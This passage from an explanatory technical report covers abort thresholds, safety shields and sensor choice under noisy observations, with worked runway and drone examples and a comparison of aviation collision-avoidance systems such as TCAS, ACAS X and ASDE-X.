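With three scans left, the aircraft can keep approaching even if the runway is nearly as likely to be blocked as clear, because three "clear" readings could still bring the belief that it is blocked below 0.01. The abort limit drops with each scan because fewer readings remain to lower that belief. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) describes the general pattern for finite-horizon stopping problems, in which the sets of beliefs at which stopping is best are nested, each inside the next.

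The same thing happens in a problem from Kaelbling et al. (1998). A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward of 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one step left, it is best to open a door if the probability that the tiger is behind it is below 0.10. With four steps left, the probability must be below 0.06. If the game goes on indefinitely, the best plan is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. A simple counter can carry out this plan without calculating probabilities. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference must be five.

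Kaelbling et al. also explain that a fixed plan, such as "wait, then land only after a clear reading", has an expected cost in each state, so its cost is linear in the belief. With one scan left, the three useful plans give the lines 100*p*, 1 and 0.1 + 20.7*p*, and the value function is the lowest of these at each value of *p*. Longer horizons add more lines.

If aborting is best at two beliefs, it is also best at any mixture of them. Costs are linear in the belief, so any plan that beat aborting at the mixture would also beat it at one of the two original beliefs. Krishnamurthy (2015) proves in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* that, for stopping problems in general, the beliefs at which stopping is best form a convex set, which for two states is a single interval. The beliefs at which continuing is best need not form a convex set, and with three or more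 states they can fall into separate regions.

In one classic problem, a machine breaks at a random time and an observer with noisy readings must announce the break. A false announcement carries a penalty of 1, and each scan of delay after the break adds a fixed penalty. If the observer is certain that the machine has broken, waiting only adds delay, so announcing is best. The interval of beliefs where announcing is best therefore always extends to certainty, and the rule reduces to a single threshold on the belief.

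### When aborting takes time

A go-around on the runway is almost immediate, but a drone that abandons its task still has to fly home and may fail on the way. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) study this case in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*. Their system is healthy, defective or failed. A failure is obvious when it occurs, but the operator must infer a defect from noisy signals. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025) note in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* that existing abort policies typically count the shocks a system has suffered and assume that the detector is perfect.

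Let M be the cost of an unfinished mission and S the cost of losing the drone. Let *a* be the probability that the drone fails if it carries on to the end and then returns, and *r* the probability that it fails if it returns now. Carrying on costs (M + S)*a*, and aborting costs M + S*r*. Aborting is therefore cheaper when

S(*a* − *r*) > M(1 − *a*)

The left side is the loss that an early return prevents. The right side is the value of the missions that would have succeeded anyway. The table shows an invented example in which M and S are both 1.

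| Condition of the drone | Failure probability if it carries on | Failure probability if it returns now | Cost of carrying on | Cost of aborting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Early defect | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Close to failure | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.94 |

Aborting is best only in the middle row. A drone that is close to failure will probably crash on the way home too, so continuing is better because it gives a small chance of finishing the job. If the operator is sure that there is a defect but not how far it has progressed, aborting is best until the probability of "close to failure" reaches 0.83, and continuing is better above that.

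This calculation leaves out the option of aborting later. Sun and colleagues include it and prove that a mission has up to three stages. In the first, the operator should abort when the belief in a defect exceeds a limit. In the middle stage, aborting is best only if the belief lies in an interval, which may be empty or have an upper end below certainty. In the last stage, aborting is never worthwhile, because finishing takes hardly longer than returning at once, so *a* and *r* are almost equal. So in their model, the common rule of aborting as soon as a defect is confirmed can't be optimal.

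The proof assumes that the return never gets shorter as the mission goes on. For the last stage, it also assumes that a defective system never becomes less likely to fail. The middle stage disappears if the return takes no time, as is roughly true for an aircraft that can climb away at any moment.

On the runway, the abort limit falls as the last chance to abort approaches, because fewer readings remain to wait for. For the drone, the benefit of aborting also shrinks, and this eventually outweighs the effect of having fewer readings, so the limit rises. The same applies to an aircraft that is too low or too slow to climb safely.

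### The drone case study

Sun and colleagues simulated a drone that flies 25 minutes to a power line, inspects it for 135 minutes and returns. Once a minute, a program turns five flight measurements into a green or red light. The light is red with probability 0.263 if the drone is healthy and 0.899 if it is defective. An unfinished mission and a lost drone each cost 2,000.

The time from defect to failure is difficult to model. In one version, half of the defects bring the drone down after about half an hour on average and the other half after about 160 minutes. A drone that has flown for an hour with a defect therefore has the slower type with probability 0.96, so its outlook has improved. A three-state Markov model can't account for how long the defect has lasted, so Sun and colleagues split the defective state into 50 short phases.

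They compared their policy with a simple Markov model and two rules of thumb, over 10,000 simulated missions each.

| Policy | Cost per mission | Missions completed | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort after a set number of red lights within a time window | 1,293 | 62% | 27% |
| Abort if predicted remaining life is too short | 1,249 | 67% | 29% |
| Three-state Markov model | 1,295 | 62% | 27% |
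| Model with 50 phases | 1,116 | 69% | 25% |

The simple Markov model uses beliefs and an optimal policy, but it cost 16% more than the detailed model and did no better than counting red lights. The largest gaps occurred when an unfinished mission cost 8,000. Sun and colleagues describe these gaps as near 20%, but the figures work out to 17% to 18%. When an unfinished mission cost 500, the simple model was only 1% worse. In another version, where the time to failure had a single peak, it was 5% worse in the main setting.

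A better model would have helped much more than a better sensor. When the light's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 30%, the cost of the detailed policy rose by less than 2%, because one reading a minute leaves plenty of chances to correct a mistake. The simple model did worse with the best light than the detailed model did with the worst.

These percentages depend on the setup. Sun and colleagues raised the failure rates so the simulations would contain enough failures to compare, and even the best policy lost a quarter of the drones. The detailed policy also had the simulator's exact failure-time distribution, which an operator would have to estimate from a small number of real failures. The policy took almost six hours to compute, but that happens before the flight, and decisions in flight are quick.

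### What this means for a fixed alarm limit

No single limit is right for the whole approach. With a limit of 0.01, a monitor aborts at a belief of 0.02 even if a free scan is left, and its expected loss is 1 instead of 0.514. With a limit of 0.043, it lands at a belief of 0.03 after the last scan, and its expected loss is 3 instead of 1.

In the runway example with a vehicle that does not move, a limit computed in advance for each remaining scan solves this, because one number describes the whole belief. In larger models, the trace risk is not enough. Suppose it is 0.02 in two situations. In the first, a vehicle that will not move may already be on the runway, and one more reading cuts the expected cost to 0.514. In the second, the runway is certainly clear, but a vehicle may enter after the last scan. No reading can help, so the aircraft should abort now. A monitor that reports only the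 trace risk gives the pilot the same number in both situations.

Changing the state-risk function can't fix this, because the trace risk is linear in the belief, while the value function is a minimum over several lines. A program that decides whether to wait needs the belief itself, or a table computed from it in advance.

Simulations of a different system also favour using the belief. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) deals with computer models that run alongside a physical system and can drift away from it. Over 1,000 simulated runs, a policy based on beliefs earned more reward than fixed rules for when to intervene, and recovered most of the advantage of a policy with access to the true state.

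### Average risk or worst-case risk?

The cost rule needs a single probability, but when the driver's choices are left open, the monitor has a range of probabilities. Using the average or the worst case affects whether the aircraft lands only if that range includes the limit.

The argument for deciding by the worst case is that the two mistakes are so unequal. An unnecessary abort loses at most 1, while landing on a blocked runway loses 99 more than aborting would. Using an average also requires guessing how often drivers wait or go.

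Aborting based on the worst-case risk after each reading can be a bad policy overall. In the earlier sighting example, a perfect camera reports only whether a vehicle is in view, and the driver of a vehicle clear of the runway may stay in view or leave. Suppose the runway is blocked with probability 0.001. The worst-case risk after a sighting is still 1, so the monitor aborts. The table gives the average cost per approach of this rule and of always landing.

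| Rule | Clear vehicles always stay in view | Clear vehicles always leave |
|---|---|---|
| Abort after a sighting | 1 | 0.001 |
| Always land | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who compares the rules before any flight, using only the worst column for each, would choose to land every time, with a loss of 0.1 instead of 1. A pilot who applies the same principle after a sighting would abort. So minimising the worst case after each reading can produce a rule with a much higher worst-case loss overall.

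The pilot's position is reasonable, because if clear vehicles always leave view, this landing ends in a collision. The case for the worst-case rule is weaker for the designer, who is responsible for all the approaches. If recordings showed that at least one clear vehicle in ten stays in view, the worst-case risk would drop to 0.0099, just below the limit, and both the pilot and the designer would land.

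Statisticians who study quick change detection are split in a similar way. Krishnamurthy describes one approach, which assigns a probability distribution to the time of the change and minimises an expected loss. The other assumes no distribution for that time and minimises the worst-case delay in detecting the change, while limiting how often false alarms occur.

### Prices or probability caps?

The second approach also replaces one of the penalties with a cap on risk. Many engineers prefer caps because penalties are hard to defend. Sun and colleagues, for example, call the penalty for a failed mission subjective and test five values of it. A cap such as "at most one collision in a million landings" avoids assigning a value to lives, and others can check whether the system meets it.

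Penalties can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023), a robot gains 1,000 points for reaching a flag and loses 1 per move and 5 for hitting an obstacle. A standard planner drove it into an obstacle, since a collision loses fewer points than a detour of six moves. The paper adds a shield that blocks any action after which the robot could no longer be certain of avoiding obstacles and reaching the flag. The shield kept the robots safe in the paper's tests with little extra planning time. On the runway, a rule that allows no chance of collision would abort every landing, because the camera misses one vehicle in five and no number of "clear" readings brings the estimated probability of a vehicle to zero.

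Any cap above zero on the collision probability implies how bad a collision is relative to a go-around, though few people who set a cap work out that ratio. Take the 2% chance of a blocked runway with one free scan, and suppose that the collision probability must not exceed 0.01 and that go-arounds should be as rare as possible. Using the camera reading on every approach gives a collision probability of 0.004, which is below the cap. To minimize go-arounds, the aircraft would therefore ignore the reading on three approaches in eight, chosen at random, and land anyway. That cuts go-arounds from 11.4% of approaches to 7.1%, and it amounts to treating a collision as about 7 times as bad as a go-around. With a cap of 0.001, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 220.

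A plan can also satisfy a cap on its overall risk while exceeding that cap after some sensor readings. Suppose the runway is blocked with probability 0.008 and the plan is to land whatever the camera reports next. The overall collision probability is 0.008, which satisfies a cap of 0.01. But the camera reports "blocked" on 10.6% of approaches, and on those the aircraft lands with a collision probability of 0.06. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) criticises the usual caps for averaging over future readings in this way.

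Their alternative has two settings, δ and ε. The belief must give a probability of safety of at least δ at every step, for at least a share 1 − ε of the possible sequences of readings. With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the plan to land regardless fails, because the believed probability of safety falls below 0.99 on 10.6% of approaches. The plan would pass with ε = 0.2, so the designer has to choose ε as well as δ.

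A cap on risk is least useful when every option exceeds it. The drone that is close to failure has a 0.95 chance of being lost if it carries on and a 0.94 chance if it turns back. A cap of 0.1 rules out both options, and choosing the safer one would mean giving up the mission to reduce the risk by 0.01. We can still use the cost rule to choose between them.

An aircraft monitor can combine the two approaches by applying the cap to the whole fleet and a collision penalty to each landing. A regulator can set the acceptable collision rate, and the designer can raise the penalty until simulated landings meet it. Every abort decision then uses the same penalty, and the monitor still uses the camera readings when the collision rate is below the cap. The result is only as good as the simulated landings, which have to include the rare vehicles and repeated sensor errors that cause real collisions.

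## What can be done when safe and dangerous states look alike?

Suppose part of the runway lies in a dip that the camera cannot see into. A truck stalled there looks the same to the camera as an empty runway, so in both cases the camera reports "clear" with probability 0.9 and "blocked" with probability 0.1. If the monitor starts with a probability of 0.02 that a truck is there, a "clear" reading multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and a "blocked" reading multiplies them by 0.1/0.1. Both ratios are 1, so after a thousand readings the estimate is still 0.02. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not change this, because filtering and unrolling use a reading only through its probability in each state.

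Earlier readings in the trace may help. If the camera recorded the truck driving towards the dip, the trace is more probable with a truck in the dip than without one. The trace cannot distinguish the two states if, taken as a whole, it is equally probable in both.

### A limit on every safety check

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves how much this ambiguity limits a safety check. In *runtime assurance*, an untrusted program such as a learned controller proposes actions, and a second program either allows each one or switches to a backup that engineers have verified. In the runway example, the autopilot proposes landing and the backup is a go-around.

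Take one state in which landing is safe and one in which it is not. Let α be the probability that the check permits landing in the dangerous state, and β the probability that it refuses landing in the safe one. Let δ be the *total variation distance* between the readings in the two states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of traces. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The check's decision depends only on the readings, and perhaps on some random numbers of its own, so its probability of permitting a landing can differ by at most δ between the two states. That probability is α in the dangerous state, so it is at most α + δ in the safe state. It is also 1 − β in the safe state, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

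For one reading from the usual runway camera, δ is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so α + β is at least 0.3. The rule "land after a clear reading" achieves this minimum, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Suppose that in fog the camera reports "blocked" with probability 0.15 on a blocked runway and 0.10 on a clear one. The table gives the smallest possible α + β when the vehicle does not move and the camera's errors are independent.

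| Readings | Usual camera | Camera in fog | Truck in the dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.45 | 1 |

With one reading in fog, a check that permits landing on a blocked runway at most 1% of the time must refuse at least 94% of safe landings. More readings slowly improve the check in fog, but they never help with the dip.

### What the theorem does not rule out

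The error rate α is conditional on the dangerous state, so it does not depend on how often that state occurs. If a truck sits in the dip on one approach in a million, a check that permits every landing has α = 1 and β = 0, yet only one landing in a million ends in a collision. A designer who weighs average losses may accept that risk, but the theorem matters to one who wants a guarantee in every state, however rare. Wan and colleagues note that their classification of remedies is incomplete once someone deliberately accepts a small risk.

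An engineer can also remove the dangerous state before the flight, for example with a barrier that keeps vehicles out of the dip. Otherwise, the system can choose an action that is safe in both states, such as a go-around, without having to determine which state it is in.

### Acting on the set of possible states

A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can apply this last remedy at every step. The simplest type tracks which states are still possible and ignores their probabilities.

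Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor. Each move to the right takes it one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1. Cell 5 is a pit. Cell 3 has a floor marker, which the robot's sensor always detects and never reports elsewhere. After one move, the robot could be in cell 2 or 3. If the sensor reports the marker, only cell 3 remains possible, and otherwise only cell 2. In general, the new set of possible states contains every state that the robot could have reached from the old set with its last action and in which the latest reading could occur.

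The shield permits another move from cell 2, because it ends in cell 3 or 4, but blocks one from cell 3, because it could end in the pit. Without the marker, both cells would remain possible, so the shield would block the move even though the chance of falling into the pit is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The shield must also account for what happens after the next move. If the floor slopes so steeply that a robot in cell 4 slides into the pit, cell 4 is as bad as the pit, and the shield must block the move from cell 2 as well. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) compute a *winning region* before the robot starts. This is a collection of sets of possible states from which some plan never enters danger and reaches the goal with probability 1. During the run, the shield permits an action only if every set that could follow is in the region. Because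 the permitted risk is zero, a move with probability 0.001 counts as much as one with probability 0.9. The shield therefore remains correct whatever the probabilities are, and the designer only has to list which moves and readings are possible.

The difficulty is the number of sets, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for a maze with 65 states. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of states. To avoid listing the sets, the three researchers' program looks for a simple plan, in which each action depends only on the present reading, and stores the sets from which that plan succeeds. It then looks for other simple plans, counting arrival at any stored set as success. A plan that works for a set also works for every smaller set inside it, so the program stores only the largest ones. This took 30 seconds on a laptop for the 65-state maze.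 The program may miss part of the region, in which case the shield blocks some safe actions but still permits no dangerous ones.

Wan and colleagues give another reason to compute the permitted actions before the controller proposes anything. Suppose a check instead tests each proposal separately and wrongly passes 5% of the dangerous ones. If the errors are independent and the controller keeps proposing dangerous actions until one passes, the probability that one passes is 0.40 within ten attempts and 0.92 within fifty.

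### Building a large shield from small ones

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block steps into danger there. If a part doesn't contain the goal, its shield uses the border with a part that leads towards the goal as a substitute.

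During the run, each small shield receives the possible states that lie in its part, and the robot can take only actions that all the shields permit. For example, if the robot could be in either the top-left or the top-right quarter, the shields for both quarters must permit the action. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shields never let the robot enter a dangerous state, provided that the parts together cover the whole model and every possible starting state. The proof does not guarantee progress, because two shields could each permit some actions but have none in common, leaving the robot stuck.

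The table compares how many seconds it takes to compute one large shield and to compute the small ones. In the interception task, the robot must catch another robot before it escapes.

| Task | States | One shield | Small shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Maze | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Maze | 401 | over 100,000 | 1,605 |
| Evasion | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Interception | 49,235 | over 100,000 | 4,601 |

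The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in model size, but the table does not support that figure. The largest model with a listed size is about five times as large as the largest one for which a single shield finished. One evasion model was larger still, but the paper does not give its size.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu also used the shields in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and, without a shield, would have to enter dangerous states to learn to avoid them.

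| Setting | Violations while learning | Violations afterwards | Successful runs while learning | Successful runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Small shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The zero counts follow from the proof as long as the simulator makes only the moves in the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reported identical unshielded counts as averages over six tasks and 5,000 learning runs. The 2025 tests used only four tasks, so the unshielded counts probably come from the older experiments. The success rates are more informative about the drawback of dividing the shield. Robots with small shields reached the goal less often while learning but did equally well in the end.

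### When improbable states count in full

On the small runway, a set-based shield would abort every landing, as would any rule that allows no chance of collision. Scarbro and Mangal point out that such a shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. On a taxiing task with error rates from the TaxiNet network, they found that safety could not be guaranteed for any set of possible states, and the shield blocked almost every run from the first step. In a maze with 50 states and only three possible readings, the shield left the robot stuck in 98% to 99% of runs.

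Shields that use probabilities did better on the taxiing task. One kept a single belief and permitted an action if it was safe enough under that belief. With this shield, the aircraft left its safe range in 35.5% of 200 runs and got stuck in 15.5%. Scarbro and Mangal's main shield, which checks each action against a whole set of beliefs, reduced these failures to 25.5% but increased stuck runs to 21.5%. On the maze, it reduced failures from 16% to 6% but increased stuck runs from 52% to 80%.

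The method failed in a quarter of the taxiing runs, which is consistent with its safety guarantee. At that setting, each permitted action must be safe with probability at least 0.9, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. Raising the requirement to 0.95 increases this to 0.36, but in the tests failures rose to 34%, and 26.5% of runs got stuck. In a pole-balancing task where each reading nearly identifies the state, every shield kept 97% to 99% of runs safe, so the extra computation brought no benefit.

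### Choosing where to look

A system that cannot tell which of two states it is in may be able to take a reading that separates them. In an evasion task tested by Carr, Junges and colleagues, the robot could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked the moves south and east, so the robot scanned, which reduced the possible locations of its pursuer.

In the runway example, adding a second camera that sees into the dip as well as the first sees the rest of the runway would raise δ for one reading from 0 to 0.7 and lower the smallest possible α + β from 1 to 0.3. If none of the available sensors can separate the two states, no method of choosing among them helps. Wan and colleagues prove that this holds even when each choice depends on the earlier readings.

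*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion to their paper, describes a subtler failure that more readings cannot fix. Suppose landing is safe only if the position of a truck's cab plus the length of its trailer stays below some limit, and the camera measures only the cab. With enough readings, the monitor can distinguish a near cab from a far one with any desired reliability, but it still cannot certify the landing because the trailer could be any length. A designer who wants to permit more actions should therefore measure the unknown quantity that prevents their certification, which may not be the easiest one to measure.

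Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, train a program to choose sensors for this purpose. At each step it may query one sensor or none. Its aim is to reduce uncertainty about whether the system will enter an unsafe state now or within the next *k* steps. They measure that uncertainty by *entropy*, which for an event with probability *p* is

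H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. If the only question is whether the runway is blocked now, and the probability that it is blocked is 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A "blocked" reading from the usual camera raises it to almost 1 bit, and a "clear" reading lowers it to 0.16 bits. The average entropy after a reading, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 0.31 bits, so querying the camera reduces entropy by 0.16 bits on average.

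Focusing on safety changes which sensor is best. Suppose another truck is equally likely to be at either end of a distant taxiway and cannot reach the runway before touchdown. Locating it would remove one bit of uncertainty about the scene but none about whether the landing is safe, so a program that minimised total uncertainty would choose the wrong sensor.

Udupa and Fu use a neural network that takes the past queries and readings and gives a probability for each possible next query. For any history, filtering with the model gives the same belief and entropy regardless of how the network chose its queries. Training therefore changes only how often each history occurs. It simulates many runs and adjusts the network to make low-entropy histories more common. A second term in the objective penalises the cost of the queries.

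The test used a simulated map with 45 places, where a robot had to visit one laboratory before another without hitting either of two moving obstacles. Ten sensors each covered one to four places and missed what was there 15% of the time. Each run lasted 30 steps, with a penalty per step of 5 for keeping the same sensor on, 10 for switching to another, and 0 for making no query. The table gives the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of safety and the outcome, which is 1 if safe and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

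| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained queries | True state known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

In these three cases, the trained program closed about 70% to 75% of the gap between random queries and perfect information, and spent 12% to 15% less on sensors. With a higher penalty on queries, it spent about 73% less than random querying and still predicted better three steps ahead. The last column rises with the horizon because the robot and the obstacles move at random, and sensors can't measure future moves.

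But random querying is a weak baseline. Udupa and Fu did not compare their program with a simple rule such as querying the sensor nearest the robot's expected position, so the results do not show how much the training contributed. The program also had the exact model of the robot and the obstacles.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which readings matter for a decision. It is highest when the probability of danger is 0.5. But if a collision is 100 times as bad as a go-around, another reading is most useful when that probability is 0.01, where the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A program that minimised entropy would tend to use its queries on approaches that the aircraft should abort anyway.

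## How do aviation warning systems treat uncertain readings?

Regulators require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which turns imperfect readings into warnings. It is the last protection against a midair collision when flight planning and air traffic control have both failed. Its successor, ACAS X, represents the other aircraft's state as a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. At airports, ASDE-X combines radar and radio signals to map aircraft and vehicles on the ground, and alerts controllers when it predicts a conflict.

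### TCAS: one best estimate

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft every second or every five seconds, depending on the threat. Each aircraft's transponder automatically replies with the aircraft's altitude, and the time the reply takes to arrive gives the distance.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS decides when to alert pilots. A tracker reduces the other aircraft's replies to one estimate of its position and speed, and TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. It alerts the pilots if the time to the closest approach and the predicted miss distance are below set limits. A *traffic advisory* only tells them to look for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory* tells them to climb, descend or change their vertical speed, and takes priority over a controller's instructions.

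TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the weakest instruction in that direction that provides enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of separation. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute achieves this, so TCAS does not instruct the pilot to descend at 2,500.

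If the track of the other aircraft is very uncertain, TCAS gives no resolution advisory. Otherwise it treats the estimated track as correct and uses many extra rules to compensate for sensor errors.

According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that if one aircraft has TCAS, the risk of a midair collision falls to about 13% of what it would be without the system. If both aircraft have it and both crews follow the advice, the risk falls to about 1.6%. Both figures are below the international targets for such systems, which Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) give as 18% and 4% in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*.

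TCAS depends on pilots following its advice. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller whose instruction conflicted with TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another. TCAS also gives many needless alerts in busy airspace, and its rules interact in so many ways that engineers have found it hard to reduce these alerts without making the system less safe.

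### ACAS X: an average over the belief

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. Before any flight, a computer works backwards from the time of the conflict, as in the touchdown calculation, and stores the expected loss of each manoeuvre in each state. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. A near collision has a large loss, while giving, strengthening or reversing advice has a small one. The designers model the other pilot's choices as random accelerations that average zero, whereas Junges and colleagues leave the driver's choices open.

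In flight, ACAS X filters the readings into a probability distribution over possible states, which it stores as a set of weighted samples. For each manoeuvre, it averages the stored losses over the samples, and it chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest average.

Suppose another aircraft is approaching and will pass either just above or just below. A collision has a loss of 100, and issuing advice has a loss of 1. Moving away from the other aircraft now avoids a collision, while moving towards it leads to one with probability 0.6. Moving away one scan later leads to a collision with probability 0.04. These numbers are invented.

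| Manoeuvre | Loss if the other aircraft is above | Loss if it is below | Average if "above" has probability 0.8 | Average if "above" has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 61 | 1 | 49 | 58 |
| Descend | 1 | 61 | 13 | 4 |
| No advice yet | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a probability of 0.8, descending has an average loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 61 = 13, so waiting is better. At 0.95, descending is best. A program that treated the more likely state as certain would order a descent at both probabilities, and even at 0.51.

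A program that gave no advice below a set level of confidence could make the same choices as ACAS X in this table, but it would not account for how much time is left. Suppose the next scan is the last at which a manoeuvre can help, and the probability of "above" is still 0.8. Moving the wrong way now leads to a collision with probability 0.64, and doing nothing leads to one with probability 0.5. Descending has an average loss of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 65 = 17, compared with 50 for giving no advice, so ACAS X would advise a descent, while the other program would give no advice.

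Katz and colleagues show similar behaviour in a simplified version of the real table. When the two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the best choice early on is to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. Very late in an encounter, the best choice in one region is to give no advice, because neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision, just as the drone that was close to failure had no good option.

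### The shortcut and its weakness

The 5 in the last row of the table depends on the pilot making the right manoeuvre at the next scan, which is possible only if the other aircraft's position is certain by then. ACAS X assumes this certainty throughout. It solves the problem as an MDP, in which the state is always known, and uses the belief only to average the results. This method, called *QMDP*, assumes that all uncertainty about the present state will vanish after one step.

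If the next scan instead adds no information, the probability of "above" stays at 0.8 and waiting has an average loss of 17, not 5. Descending immediately has an average loss of 13, so ACAS X was wrong to wait. If the next scan settles the question with probability *q* and otherwise adds nothing, waiting has an average loss of 5*q* + 17(1 − *q*), which is below 13 only if *q* is more than 1/3.

QMDP assigns no value to the information an action would provide, because it assumes the state will be fully known after the next step.

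This compromise is reasonable when new readings arrive every second whatever the pilot does and their errors are independent. The belief then usually sharpens quickly, and the calculation in flight is only a table lookup and an average. The assumption is least safe when errors persist. Katz and colleagues note that errors in the estimated direction of the other aircraft are correlated over time, so another second of readings may not correct them.

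### Fewer alerts, and fewer warnings of close passes

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published the most detailed comparison in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, with TCAS and with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant for airliners.

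| Measure | Result for ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit if pilots follow the advice | 16% to 24% greater |
| Safety benefit if one pilot does not | about 47% greater |
| Number of resolution advisories | about 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger a resolution advisory | 85%, compared with 97% |

The last row shows the drawback of the quieter system, ACAS Xa, which gave no instruction in 15% of the very close encounters. In all of these cases the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them. It still recommended teaching pilots that some close passes will bring no advice. TCAS was also slightly safer than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

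The simulated encounters came from a model based mainly on European radar data from 2015 and 2016. The model did not include future kinds of traffic, so EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service. Flight tests had already uncovered problems that had not appeared in simulation. During nine months of trial flights across the United States, engineers found they needed to change the traffic advisories and adjust the tracker, according to Katz and colleagues.

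Midair collisions between jets now occur only about once in 650 million flight hours, so nearly all alerts from any collision warning system will inevitably concern aircraft that would have missed each other. Even when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, the standard definition of a near collision, the chance of a collision is below 0.1.

The balance between alerts and collisions depends on the losses that the designers assign to each, much like the abort limit for a landing. Adjusting ACAS X took 15 months of alternating simulations and changes. In the 2022 study of speed advisories, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues supplemented the existing vertical or horizontal advice with advice to speed up or slow down. The collision risk fell slightly, but the number of alerts rose significantly.

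### When ACAS X will enter service

No airliner uses ACAS Xa yet. European Union law accepts either ACAS Xa or the older TCAS II on aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers, FlightGlobal reported, and US operating rules also accept either system. But Maggard (2023), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official, noted in the presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* that no manufacturer had applied for approval of an ACAS Xa unit by September 2023.

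*KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), an article in the trade publication AIN, attributes the delay to the FAA requiring ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types, not on new aircraft of existing types. A product manager at the equipment maker ACSS told AIN that he therefore expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040, unless Congress speeds up the process. ACSS plans to certify the drone version in 2027 and the helicopter version around 2029.

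Congress has focused on improving the readings. On 18 November 2026, Walsh reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.

### What ASDE-X received at LaGuardia

ASDE-X was running at LaGuardia when the landing jet hit the fire truck in March 2026. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), seven emergency vehicles were waiting together on taxiway D to cross runway 4. None had a transponder, so ASDE-X could detect them only by radar, and only intermittently. They stood so close together that their radar targets kept merging and separating.

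At the time of the accident, the controllers' display showed two targets there instead of seven. ASDE-X could not establish what the investigators call "high-confidence tracks", so it could not compare any truck's path with the aircraft's. It predicted no conflict and gave no alert. Technicians had done the weekly maintenance the day before, and the report mentions no equipment fault.

The table gives the last minutes before the collision, with the aircraft's distance from the crossing at taxiway D.

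| Time | Aircraft | Fire truck and tower |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | On a 5-mile final approach | The controller clears the aircraft to land |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles away | Red runway lights come on; the truck is stopped 460 feet from the runway |
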